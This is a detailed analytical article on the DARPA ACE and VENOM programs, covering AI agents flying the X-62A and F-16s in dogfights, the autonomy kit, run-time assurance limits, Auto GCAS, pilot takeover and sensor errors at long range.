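ACE reached a full-size fighter sooner than planned. DARPA had originally meant to use small drones, followed by L-39 jets in 2023, but ACE skipped the drones and went straight to the X-62A. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, then running ACE, said this saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

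The jet flew 12 times under AI control between December 1 and 16, 2022. ACE shared these flights with Autonomous Air Combat Operations, an AFRL program whose agents fought at long range, while ACE's agents dogfought. All the opponents were simulated, so an agent that misjudged a turn could not collide with its opponent. Engineers could switch between the two programs' agents in minutes, and pilots sometimes finished tests for both within hours.

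EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied ACE's agents. Shield AI had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in 2021. Hefron reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He didn't say what they were, though finding them was one of the main reasons to fly.

By September 2023, ACE had completed 21 test flights in three periods. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of software during that work, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That averages nearly 4,800 lines per flight, and The War Zone reported that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily during the tests. These changes show how quickly the team could work on this aircraft, but the line count doesn't measure how much the agents improved,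 because a one-line change can matter more than a thousand-line one. The 12 flights in December can't be added to the 21, because some of them were probably already counted and others may have been purely AFRL's.

AI agents in the X-62A first flew against a real opponent in September 2023, when they spent a couple of weeks facing an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. The X-62A began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones, and finally met the F-16 nose to nose. Starting with defense was presumably safer because the human pilot in the attacking jet could control the distance between the two aircraft.

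In the nose-to-nose fights, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. This is probably their closing speed, which two jets would reach by flying head-on at 600 mph each. At that speed they would cover 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot would have had very little time to notice and correct a bad turn, so the crew must have had considerable confidence in the agents, the safety trips or both.

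Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI during these dogfights. A speaker in DARPA's video said the agents broke none of the training rules, which set the safety and ethical norms for practice combat. These results, the best published from ACE, show that a learned agent can maneuver hard around another crewed aircraft without its safety pilot having to step in.

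It is less clear how often the agent made mistakes. The statement that no pilot touched the switch covers only the dogfights, not the earlier flights in which engineers would expect most of the trouble. It also doesn't cover safety trips, which disconnect the agent automatically. Neither agency has published how many trips occurred, so the agent could have set off several without a pilot touching the switch.

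### Who won

Officials told reporters in April 2024 that the AI agents had performed well but withheld the win-loss record for "national security" reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Hefron said that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing". That is fair, because an AI that starts a fight with its opponent behind it may fly well and still lose, and the team was increasing the difficulty in steps for safety. But that is a reason to publish the starting positions along with the results. The score still matters, particularly since the 5–0 simulator win in 2020 did so much to make the program famous.

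DARPA did not say how many dogfights took place or give a breakdown by team. The public figures come from its video, an Air Force release and interviews, so there is no flight-test report to check them against.

That month Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that the company's fighter AI wins 99.9% of its engagements. In the published quotation he didn't say whom it fights or whether the fights are simulated. Both matter because a simulator can supply thousands of fights against weak opponents. When he gave the interview, the X-62A had flown only a few weeks of dogfights against a crewed jet, or somewhat more if its tests in early 2024 were of the same kind. The 99.9% figure can't have been measured in real dogfights unless there were far more of them than anyone has reported.

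Col. James Valpiani, who then commanded the Test Pilot School and later ran DARPA's side of VENOM, said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for systems that control an aircraft. The X-62A could still fly its agents because it is a research aircraft, and nobody had to show that the agents were safe without the trips and the safety pilot. An Air Force unit would have to show this before it could rely on an agent alone.

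### The secretary's flight

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat of the X-62A on May 2, 2024, while AI agents flew it against a crewed F-16. The flight lasted about an hour. An Associated Press reporter watched on the condition that the story not be published until the flight was over. The reporter described speeds above 550 mph, turns at five times the force of gravity, and the two jets passing within 1,000 feet of each other (PBS News' *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride*).

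Kendall said that the jets flew about ten or a dozen set situations and that he started the automation with a button on his stick, DefenseScoop reported. In one, the jets chased each other in a circle, each trying to get into position to launch a missile, according to Defense One (2024). Engineers normally test aircraft in set situations because they can repeat them and compare the results. In this flight, that meant people chose where each fight would start and when to begin the next one.

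Official accounts differ slightly on how much the AI did. Hatch and Kozaitis, in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, wrote that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the entire flight. The U.S. Air Force's *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* limits the claim to "several test runs against an adversary aircraft". The narrower version is easier to believe, since Kendall pressed a button on the stick between runs and neither account describes an agent taking off or landing.

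Kendall called the contest "roughly an even fight" against a very good pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, which is the closest thing to a public score from the X-62A. But if the AI had won, say, six of twelve fights, its true win rate against that pilot in those situations could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%, at 95% confidence. Kendall also thought the AI would have beaten a less experienced pilot, which is plausible, but no such pilot took part. The AP reported that some AI versions on the jet were already beating human pilots, but it didn't give figures or describe the conditions of the fights.

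After landing, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust this still-developing AI to decide whether to launch weapons. That conclusion goes well beyond what he had seen, because the published accounts of the flight describe maneuvering for position. A decision to fire also depends on identifying the target correctly, knowing who else is nearby and following orders about when force is allowed. An agent could be excellent at turning fights and bad at all three. The same AP story quoted the International Committee of the Red Cross on its "serious concerns about ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software".

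The flight showed that the Air Force trusted the whole arrangement, with its agent, safety trips and safety pilot, enough to put its civilian head on board. The AP described the flight as a public statement of confidence. Engineers would learn the most from the record of how each of those ten or a dozen situations went, which the Air Force has not released.

### Skyborg

At the same time, the Air Force was developing autonomy for uncrewed aircraft under an AFRL program, Skyborg. Unlike ACE, Skyborg was meant to produce a common base of autonomy software that could move between several types of cheap aircraft flying alongside crewed ones, and to make it easier for new companies to take part. The government owned the core algorithm. According to Aviation Week & Space Technology, the algorithm learned to fly in formation, navigate and react to unexpected events on real uncrewed jets such as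 the Kratos XQ-58 Valkyrie.

These skills are more basic than dogfighting, and an uncrewed wingman would need them on every flight. Skyborg and ACE are easy to confuse because they shared equipment. The Air Force added SACS to the X-62A partly to support Skyborg, and contractors have tried ACE's algorithms on the Valkyrie and other uncrewed aircraft. Aviation Week reported in 2024 that the Air Force's project to write combat software for its future uncrewed wingmen builds on both programs.

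### One jet at a time

The X-62A can carry several agents on one flight, but only one can fly it at a time. VISTA typically made one or two flights a day during a test, or as many as four when time was short, according to Thurling and Landers. At two a day, ACE could have finished its 21 flights in under three weeks, so flying time was not the only thing limiting its pace. Search describes dozens of organizations to coordinate, months of detailed flight planning, and teams that spent months just learning the program's software. One team from the Air Force's partnership with MIT trained a new type of neural network and flew it within six months, which he presents as fast. He adds that teams often gave up trying other algorithms in order to keep to the schedule.

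Having only one X-62A makes such delays worse. ACE and AFRL had to share it with each other and with the school's students, and nobody can fly an agent on it while it is in the hangar for an upgrade.

Having only one research jet also limits the kinds of combat that engineers can test. Despite ACE's plans for larger fights, Aviation Week later described the program as limited to one-on-one dogfights. Engineers can give the X-62A a simulated partner, but they can't use it to find out what happens when two AI-controlled jets turn toward the same airspace and lose their radio link.

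The jet's equipment is another problem. It began as one model of F-16 and later received the flight-control computer and avionics of another, in addition to its experimental systems. For a long time the Air Force gave it the prefix "N," used for aircraft so heavily modified that returning them to standard condition is impractical or too expensive. During ACE, the agents received their opponent's position as data instead of finding it with sensors. The school began to change this with an infrared intercept in April 2026, but the jet's new radar and modern data links were part of the next phase of work, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

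The Air Force doesn't intend VENOM to replace the X-62A. In *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, Kohler calls the jet a "developmental testing sandbox" that complements VENOM's tests in more realistic conditions. This division of work is sensible because a team would want to try an unfamiliar agent first on the aircraft that has used safety trips for 30 years. A fleet F-16 has no second flight-control system for an agent to command, and no safety trips monitoring 200 limits. Before an agent can fly one, engineers have to build another route for its commands and another way to stop the bad ones.

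## How the kit connects the AI to the jet and limits it

The VENOM Autonomy Kit carries the AI agent's commands to the aircraft and lets the pilot cut them off. DARPA has described it only in outline. Besides the auto-throttle and the pilot's switch, the public details are that the kit connects to the flight controls and the mission systems, which include the radar and other combat equipment, and that it leaves the F-16's original flight-control and mission software unchanged. Neither agency has published a wiring diagram or described the signals, so any further explanation has to rely on general knowledge of how F-16s work.

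The kit is separate from the AI agent that flies the jet, much as a steering wheel and pedals are separate from the driver. DARPA plans to test several agents on these jets, and all will need the same connection. Some press accounts have confused the kit with the AI pilot. The Debrief's *After Surviving a Dogfight in a Test Aircraft, DARPA’s VENOM AI-Controlled Pilot* called the kit "the specific AI pilot installed in the F-16" and reported that the same AI had flown the X-62A in a dogfight months earlier. The X-62A's publicly reported dogfights took place in 2023 and 2024, and DARPA hasn't said whether any agent from them has flown at Eglin.

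DARPA hasn't named the ACE contractors that designed the kit, but the U.S. Air Force lists Calspan, Cubic, EpiSci, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works and Shield AI as the program's industry partners. Calspan and Lockheed Martin are the obvious guesses because they had already built the equivalent connection on the X-62A.

### One command, step by step

Suppose an agent decides to make a level left turn at 5 g while flying at 700 feet per second, or about 480 mph. The jet has to bank about 78 degrees, and its heading then changes about 13 degrees every second.

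The agent first has to express this as a command. On the X-62A, agents commanded the stick, rudder and throttle. VENOM's agents may do the same, or they may specify a result, such as a bank angle and a number of g, and the kit would work out the control movements needed.

The kit passes the command to the flight-control computer. In an F-16, sideways pressure on the stick requests a rate of roll, and backward pressure requests more g, rather than directly setting the position of the control surfaces. The computer compares each request with the jet's measured motion and uses hydraulic actuators to adjust the surfaces until the two agree. To start the turn, it moves the rear edges of the two wings in opposite directions, which rolls the jet. It then tilts the horizontal tail to pull the nose around.

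The Aviationist's description of the VENOM jets fits this, with the flight-control computer handling the surfaces and the auto-throttle handling thrust.

The kit could send its requests to the computer in at least two ways. It could reproduce the electrical signals that normally come from the stick's pressure sensors, or it could use an input that the computer already has for other equipment, such as the autopilot. Either method could leave the core software unchanged. A DARPA press release calls the interface "novel", which is weak evidence that it is more than a connection through the autopilot's input.

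The turn also needs more thrust. At a given speed, the drag from producing lift grows with the square of the lift, so at 5 g it is about 25 times as large as in level flight. Without more power, the jet would slow down and the turn would weaken. King wrote that the auto-throttle lets the AI regulate both the control surfaces and the thrust, but an auto-throttle controls only engine power, so The Aviationist's division is probably right. The Air Force hasn't said whether a motor moves the throttle lever or a signal goes straight to the engine's controls. A moving lever would let the pilot see and feel how much thrust the agent was commanding.

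The jet's sensors then measure the result, and the agent chooses its next command. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, agents chose commands 10 to 50 times a second. A delay anywhere in the loop makes the agent act on old information. With a delay of a fifth of a second, the jet in this example would have turned 2.6 degrees further than the agent's data showed. That is more than the full width of the cone in which AlphaDogfight agents had to hold their opponents.

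The flight-control computer protects the jet from some bad commands. It limits an F-16 to about 9 g, even if an agent requests 12 g, and allows less as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle, which helps to prevent a stall. These limits protect the airframe and work the same way whether a command comes from a pilot or an agent. A turn within them can still injure a pilot who isn't ready for it, and they don't prevent the jet from descending gently into the Gulf.

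### Leaving the core software alone

Changes to flight software are expensive because the parts of a program affect one another. If engineers change how the flight-control computer handles one input, they have to repeat many old tests and run new ones to show that it still handles all the others correctly, including rare combinations that matter only in an emergency. If the core software is unchanged, the Air Force can rely on decades of experience with it and concentrate on the new equipment. It can also make the simple safety argument that a VENOM jet with the AI switched off is an ordinary F-16 carrying some extra equipment.

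The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls the jet up when it is about to hit the ground, shows how long the other approach can take. Auto GCAS is a software update to the aircraft, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Flight testing began in 2009 and the system entered service in late 2014, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The older Block 30 F-16s needed their own flight tests and were due to get the system in 2020. The comparison is a little unfair because Auto GCAS had to be reliable enough for every F-16 pilot on every flight, while the VENOM kit only has to be safe enough for test pilots.

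DARPA's claim and the Air Force's can both be true if the new software runs on the kit's own computers and the old software runs where it always did. King wrote in 2025 that the modifications involve software as well as hardware and instruments. The Air Force Research Laboratory repeated this in July 2026, but used the word "additional". DARPA hasn't defined "core", so a small change to a cockpit display, for example, might not count.

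Even though the flight-control software is unchanged, an AI agent can send it inputs it wasn't designed for. A badly trained agent can reverse the stick 20 times a second, which no pilot can do. The actuators can move the control surfaces only at a limited speed, so rapid reversals could leave the surfaces lagging behind the commands, and the computer's next correction would come too late. Engineers therefore have to test how the flight-control computer responds to an agent, though they don't have to retest everything it does.

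Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) credits the unchanged avionics and the pilot's override with keeping "certification timelines short". This is plausible for approving test flights with a pilot on board, though neither agency has published how long approval took. The claim doesn't apply to the agents, which nobody has certified to fly without a pilot ready to take over.

The larger benefit should come with later agents, because if the kit limits what any agent can do, engineers can replace the agent without reworking the aircraft. The X-62A team once made such a change in 14 hours, but it could rely on that jet's safety trips. Neither agency has released the equivalent figure for VENOM, which would be a good indication of how efficient DARPA's "pipeline" is.

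### Testing for the worst command

The engineers began with software tests of whether the AI could communicate with the aircraft's systems. Many serious faults are communication faults. If an agent sends a bank angle of 1.2 in radians and the receiving program reads it as degrees, the jet will barely tilt when it should bank almost 70 degrees. Messages can also arrive late, in the wrong order or not at all, so the engineers must decide what the kit should do if an agent stops sending commands in the middle of a 5 g turn. Repeating the last command would keep the jet turning, while disconnecting would suddenly give control to a pilot who may have had no warning.

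The next step was hardware tests in an F-16 flight simulator, in which engineers connect real equipment to a simulated aircraft to see how it would behave in flight without risking a real jet. The limits that protect the jet and the pilot had to hold "regardless of the commands given to it", as King put it, so engineers would have to assume that the agent might give any command.

They can't check this by trying every command. Suppose an agent has four controls with only ten settings each, and makes ten decisions a second. It then has 10,000 choices at each decision and 10⁴⁰ possible sequences in a single second. The practical solution is a limit that works in the same way whatever the agent sends. For g, it could be as simple as this:

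$$n_{\text{sent}} = \min\left(n_{\max},\ \max\left(n_{\min},\ n_{\text{agent}}\right)\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of g. The subscript "agent" marks what the agent requests, and "sent" marks what the kit passes on. If the limits are 0 and 6 g, the kit changes a request for 12 g to 6 g and a request for −4 g to 0 g. Engineers can check a rule this short completely, which they can't do with a neural network.

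A second rule could limit how fast the request changes, which matters as much to the pilot's body. If g can rise by no more than 3 per second, going from 1 g to 6 g takes at least 1.7 seconds, which gives the pilot some time to brace. These rules and numbers are illustrative because the Air Force hasn't published the kit's actual ones.

A sequence of commands can be unsafe even when each command is within its limits. Pulling 6 g for two seconds is routine for a fighter pilot, but holding it for a minute is exhausting, and any turn can be fatal if it points the jet at the ground. Engineers therefore also need a check on where the aircraft is going.

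Ground tests of a complete jet covered what a simulator handles badly. A simulator relies on an estimate of how quickly the engine responds to the auto-throttle, which testers can measure on a running engine. New equipment can also interfere electrically with old equipment or draw too much power. The June check flights, made before any agent flew the jet, then showed whether the added equipment disturbed it. This sequence makes faults easier to trace because each stage introduces one main source of trouble.

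### Handing control to a backup

Run-time assurance is a separate, simpler system that checks what an AI is doing in flight and overrides it before it crosses a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, an introduction from 2021, treats such systems as safety filters, which let acceptable commands through and stop or change the others. One common version needs a backup controller that can do just one thing well, such as pull up. The agent keeps control as long as the backup could still rescue the jet a moment later:

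$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{agent}} & \text{if the backup could recover safely from } x^{+} \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before each command, the system predicts *x⁺*, the position, speed and attitude the jet would have after obeying the agent's next command, and simulates the backup taking over from there. If the simulated flight ends safely, the system sends the agent's command to the aircraft as *u*. If it ends in a crash, the backup immediately takes over *u*, while it can still prevent the crash.

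As long as the predictions are right, the agent can never reach a position it can't escape from, however badly it flies. People can therefore rely on the rule without understanding the agent's neural network. But the predictions depend on an accurate model of the jet and an accurate map of the ground.

A dive shows how the rule works. If the backup needs *t* seconds to roll the wings level and then pulls *n* g, the height lost is approximately

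$$\Delta h \approx V t \sin\gamma + \frac{V^2\,(1-\cos\gamma)}{g\,(n-1)}$$

where *V* is the jet's speed, γ is the angle of the dive and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 800 feet per second, with a one-second roll and a 5 g pull, recovery from a 30-degree dive takes about 1,070 feet. From a 60-degree dive it takes about 3,180 feet. If an agent is 2,000 feet above the ground, it can safely stay in the shallower dive for about two more seconds, but the backup should have taken over from the steeper one long ago. A fixed minimum height would interrupt the first agent too early or the second too late.

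The formula is crude, since it assumes constant speed and a constant pull, but it comes close to one real recovery. EurAsian Times reports that an F-22's collision-avoidance system took control 4,520 feet above the water, with the nose 42 degrees down and the jet flying at 800 mph. The jet came within 1,730 feet of the water, a loss of 2,790 feet. With a 5 g pull and no time for a roll, the formula gives about 2,750 feet. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the F-22's system works differently from the F-16's.

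A sudden change of controller can ruin a test even when it saves the jet. Control barrier functions offer a gentler method. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive when the jet is safe and zero at the limit, then require that

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where *ḣ* is how fast *h* is changing and α is a positive number that the engineers choose. If *h* is the height above a safety floor and α is 0.2 per second, the jet may descend at up to 400 feet per second when it is 2,000 feet above the floor, but at only 100 feet per second when it is 500 feet above it. The filter sends the permitted command closest to the one that the agent wanted, so the agent loses its freedom gradually. A real filter also has to allow for the time that a jet needs to change its descent. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to the X-62A, so engineers have at least brought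 the idea to a close relative of the VENOM jets.

### Ground-collision avoidance in service

Ordinary F-16s already have a backup, Auto GCAS, that works much like the switching rule, but with a human pilot in the agent's place. It uses the jet's navigation data, its known performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, says it does this at the last instant. The system needs no input from the pilot, but the pilot can override it.

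The system activates late by design because the U.S. Air Force requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pilots often fly low and steeply on purpose, and they would soon hate a system that kept interrupting them. Annoyance isn't a concern with an AI agent, so engineers could set wider margins for it, though too many interruptions would spoil the test flights.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since 2014. Tal Galaor, the company's head in Israel, gave the same numbers as minimums in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's page has an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The US Navy is also about to install the system on its Super Hornets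 and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Counting a save requires a judgment about what would have happened without the software. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents that the Air Force Safety Center counts as saves, but Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. The evidence for a save is much stronger when the pilot was unconscious. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, by Thuloweit, describes a trainee from an allied country who blacked out under g-forces in an F-16 and survived because the system took over.

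The record matters for VENOM because flying an undamaged jet into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The system was already in service when the trainee visited the test squadron at Edwards, but the squadron's engineers were still testing fixes to problems found in the field, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

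Whether VENOM uses Auto GCAS or any other run-time assurance is not public. DARPA didn't mention it when it announced the July flight. King's phrase "regardless of the commands" means something limits the agent, but that could be either a simple cap on g or a system that predicts recoveries.

The jets may well have arrived at Eglin with Auto GCAS. Lockheed Martin counted more than 600 Air Force F-16s that had it even before the Block 30 jets were due to get it, and a program that leaves the core software unchanged would have no reason to remove it. But an installed system isn't necessarily active while the AI is flying. Engineers would also have to decide what happens after Auto GCAS pulls the jet up, because the agent that caused the dive might dive again if it got control back immediately.

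Auto GCAS also protects only against collisions with the ground, and in a dogfight the other aircraft may be the greater danger. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a companion system, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which predicts collisions between aircraft and steers to avoid them. There is no public evidence that the VENOM jets carry it.

### The pilot as a safeguard

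If the automatic limits fail, the pilot has to stop the agent. VENOM pilots fly alone, as The Aviationist identifies all six jets as F-16Cs, the single-seat version. On the X-62A, a safety pilot in the back seat could concentrate on the aircraft while the person in front handled the test. A VENOM pilot has to watch the agent and also make sure the flight meets its test objectives.

To stop a bad maneuver, the pilot has to notice it, decide it is a mistake, and use the switch. If this takes two seconds, a jet at 700 feet per second covers 1,400 feet. In the F-22 incident, another 2.2 seconds on the same path would have used up the remaining 1,730 feet. Deciding may take the longest, because an agent's strange but sound maneuver can look wrong at first.

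The F-16's stick adds to the problem because it hardly moves. Unless the engineers have added something to drive it, the pilot can't feel the agent's commands through it and learns of a turn only when the jet begins to turn.

Fighter pilots tense their legs and abdomen before a hard turn to keep blood in their heads. Pilots who are flying the jet themselves know when the turn is coming, but some still black out. Popular Science reported that two pilots lost consciousness over the Nevada Test and Training Range in January and July 2020, and that Auto GCAS activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots woke up during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. A VENOM pilot who isn't expecting a turn may notice it too late to prepare and would be at greater risk, so it is important to limit how quickly g builds up.

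A violent maneuver can create an emergency and disable the pilot who is supposed to deal with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the automatic limits miss one dangerous command in 100 and the pilot fails to stop one in ten of those that get through. One in 1,000 dangerous commands would cause an accident. But if the commands that get through are mostly sudden, high-g ones, the pilot might miss half of them, and the accident rate would be five times higher. A pilot on board adds the most protection against slow faults, such as a gradual drift toward the edge of the test area.

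Even a prompt takeover needs careful design. At 6 g, an arm that weighs eight pounds feels as if it weighs 48, so the switch should be where the pilot's hand already is. DARPA hasn't said where VENOM's switch is. If the pilot takes over in a 5 g turn without pressing on the stick, the flight-control computer would normally command about 1 g, and the jet would suddenly stop turning. Engineers can smooth the change, for example by fading out the agent's last command over a second or so, but in an emergency the pilot wants that command gone immediately.

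The pilot must also trust the agent to the right degree. A pilot who trusts it too much will look away and react late, while one who trusts it too little will keep taking over when the agent is flying safely, and the engineers won't learn what it would have done next. DARPA's page about ACE lists the program's aims as to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust. "Increase" fits a little awkwardly with "calibrate", since more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it.

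SoarTech, one of the AlphaDogfight teams, led the first phase of this research with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. The group estimated pilots' trust from how they used the system and from physiological data, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*. It also wanted to learn whether lights or sounds could tell a pilot what the AI was doing and what it intended to do, which would help in a jet whose stick doesn't show either.

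*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in real aircraft in which nine pilots managed a mission while an agent flew their aircraft through dogfights. The researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the agent, how they divided their attention between their task and checking on the agent, and how hard they were working mentally. These measures agreed with the pilots' own ratings well enough for the researchers to treat them as signs of trust. (Highland may be Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, AIR's new manager, who has the same name.)

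The experiment did not establish whether the pilots trusted the agent appropriately, too much or too little, and Highland and colleagues left that question to later work. A pilot who rarely checks on an agent may have judged it correctly or may have stopped paying attention, and eye-movement measurements look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would also need to know how reliable the agent was.

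Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a possible remedy with some funding from ACE. Pilots worked on combat tasks during live maneuvers, with and without a system designed to help them divide their attention. With the system, they performed better, felt less mental strain and trusted the autonomy more. These results are encouraging for a solo pilot with two jobs, but the agents only appeared to control the aircraft, so the study can't show how quickly a pilot would catch a real agent's mistake. The increase in trust is also hard to interpret. It is an improvement if the pilots had been too suspicious of the autonomy, but if they already trusted it too much, the system could make them slower to take over.

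## Flying with real sensors and more aircraft

The VENOM kit carries an agent's commands to the jet and gives the agent access to the radar and other mission systems. James Valpiani, then DARPA's program manager, told Aerospace America that this was "a sea change". He said agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information. A VENOM agent will have only the information that an ordinary F-16's equipment can provide.

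The opponents on the X-62A's first AI flights were simulated, so the software that generated them could easily supply their exact positions. In the 2023 dogfights the opponent was a real F-16, but the two jets exchanged data the whole time, according to *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* from TWZ (formerly The War Zone). The AI agent could therefore get the F-16's position from the F-16 itself, although an enemy jet would not share its position. Satellite navigation usually gives a position to within a few tens of feet, whether the other jet is one mile away or fifty.

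Valpiani said VENOM agents will also have the fleet's communication systems and its "weapons flyout models". A flyout model calculates where a missile would go after launch and whether it would hit, so pilots can practice without firing one. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, an aircraft did damage as soon as its opponent was in the cone. A missile that averages 2,000 knots needs 54 seconds to cover 30 nautical miles, during which a target flying at 500 knots can travel 7.5 nautical miles in any direction, so the agent has to decide whether to shoot before it can know which way the target will turn.

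DARPA acknowledged these gaps in its earlier programs when it announced AIR in 2022. It listed integrated sensors, larger fights, uncertain knowledge of both sides and deception among the "previously avoided dimensions" of the subject, DefenseScoop reported.

### The infrared intercepts of April 2026

Valpiani also said that all previous DARPA and Air Force research on AI in combat had involved "some kind of white card", or simulation, in place of what a human pilot experiences. (In a military exercise, a white card is a note from the organizers telling people to assume that something has happened, such as a missile hit.) But about three months before he said this, an AI agent on the X-62A had used a real sensor to intercept a real aircraft.

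In the Air Force's own account, Kohler reports that the Test Pilot School flew the tests, called HAVE HEAT, at Edwards in April 2026. An official photograph in DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) shows a crew leaving for a HAVE HEAT mission on April 16, and another shows Calspan staff towing the jet out on April 22 before several more flights. The Air Force announced the tests on August 4, after Valpiani's interview.

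The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, a Lockheed Martin sensor that finds and tracks aircraft by their heat. Crewed Air Force fighters already use it. The pod sent tracking data on the target to the agent, which flew the jet into a position from which it could have attacked. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights against a T-38, a supersonic training jet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* adds that the T-38 had a crew.

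The counts come only from Lockheed Martin, which made both the pod and the agents, and Kohler's account doesn't include them. The company hasn't said how many attempts failed. Even if none did, 27 successes in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 10%. It also isn't public how far away the T-38 was when the pod found it, or whether it tried to escape. An agent could be good at intercepting a jet that flies straight and level but still do badly against one whose pilot is trying to get away, which is much harder.

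As a statement about sensors, Valpiani's claim was already out of date when he made it. He may not have counted HAVE HEAT because an intercept is only the start of a fight, and neither the Air Force nor Lockheed Martin has said that the T-38 fought back or was the target of a simulated shot. The X-62A is also still an unusual aircraft with its own flight-control system. But if simulated weapons count as a white card, VENOM will have one too, since its agents will fire simulated missiles. The fairest version of the claim is that VENOM agents will face only the simulations that human pilots train with.

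TWZ notes that the Air Force and General Atomics had already used an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet, with the same type of pod as the X-62A to demonstrate automatic detection and tracking. In January 2026 GA-ASI (2026), the General Atomics company that builds the Avenger, announced a flight in which the jet used an Anduril infrared sensor to track a crewed aircraft, calculate an intercept and simulate a shot. The Avenger was running the government's reference autonomy software, but GA-ASI paid for the flight itself, so the flight falls outside Valpiani's claim. The company says the shot would have destroyed the target, but the only evidence is a simulated missile in its own demonstration.

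Sweden had gone further at long range. Saab and its partner Helsing began flying an AI agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter on May 28, 2025. On the third flight, on June 3, Centaur fought a human-piloted Gripen D beyond visual range. The Gripen E's own sensors supplied the target data, and Centaur flew the maneuvers and cued its pilot to fire simulated weapons, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some runs cut off command-and-control data to test Centaur, EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* reported. These flights took place 13 months before an AI agent first flew a VENOM jet. They show that an agent on a modern fighter can fly a long-range fight with real sensors, though they don't contradict Valpiani, who was speaking only of American research.

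The difference between the X-62A and VENOM will probably shrink. In a parallel test series called HAVE HOLIDAYS, the school flew an outside company's agent on the X-62A and tested stricter rules for keeping agents within limits set by their operators. But the PhantomStrike radar planned for the X-62A's next upgrade is different from the one in fleet F-16s, so an agent that learned to use it would still need testing on a VENOM jet.

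### What one degree costs at fifty miles

Long-range combat is harder mainly because small errors grow with distance. Suppose a sensor measures the direction of a target, its bearing, with an error of θ. At a distance *R*, the target will seem to be out of place sideways by

$$e = R \tan\theta$$

A one-degree sensor error makes a target one nautical mile away appear about 106 feet from its true position, or roughly two F-16 lengths. At fifty nautical miles, the same error moves it about 5,300 feet. One degree is an illustrative figure, since the accuracy of the F-16's sensors in combat isn't public.

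At the shorter distance, a pilot could look out of the cockpit and see where the other jet was. At the longer distance, the error could keep the agent from telling two aircraft apart. Two enemy fighters flying side by side one nautical mile apart are separated by only about 1.1 degrees from fifty miles away. With a one-degree error, an agent might treat them as one aircraft or fire two missiles at the same one.

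Errors in position also cause errors in speed. An agent might take two bearings ten seconds apart, with the first one degree too far left and the second one degree too far right. A target flying straight at the agent would then seem to have moved about 1.75 nautical miles sideways, at nearly 630 knots. The agent could conclude that an attacking jet was flying harmlessly past.

If measurement errors are random and independent, averaging *n* measurements reduces the error by a factor of √*n*, so averaging 100 bearings would reduce a one-degree error to a tenth of a degree, and the 5,300-foot error to 530 feet. But the agent has to wait for those measurements, and the target may turn in the meantime. Averaging also doesn't reduce a constant error, such as one caused by a sensor mounted slightly crooked.

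### Late, missing and false detections

Sensor data can also be out of date. If a radar report about a jet flying at 500 knots is ten seconds old, the jet is about 1.4 nautical miles from the reported position. The agent can estimate the jet's current position from its last known speed and heading. The estimate will be good unless the jet has turned, as a pilot who suspects an attack would do.

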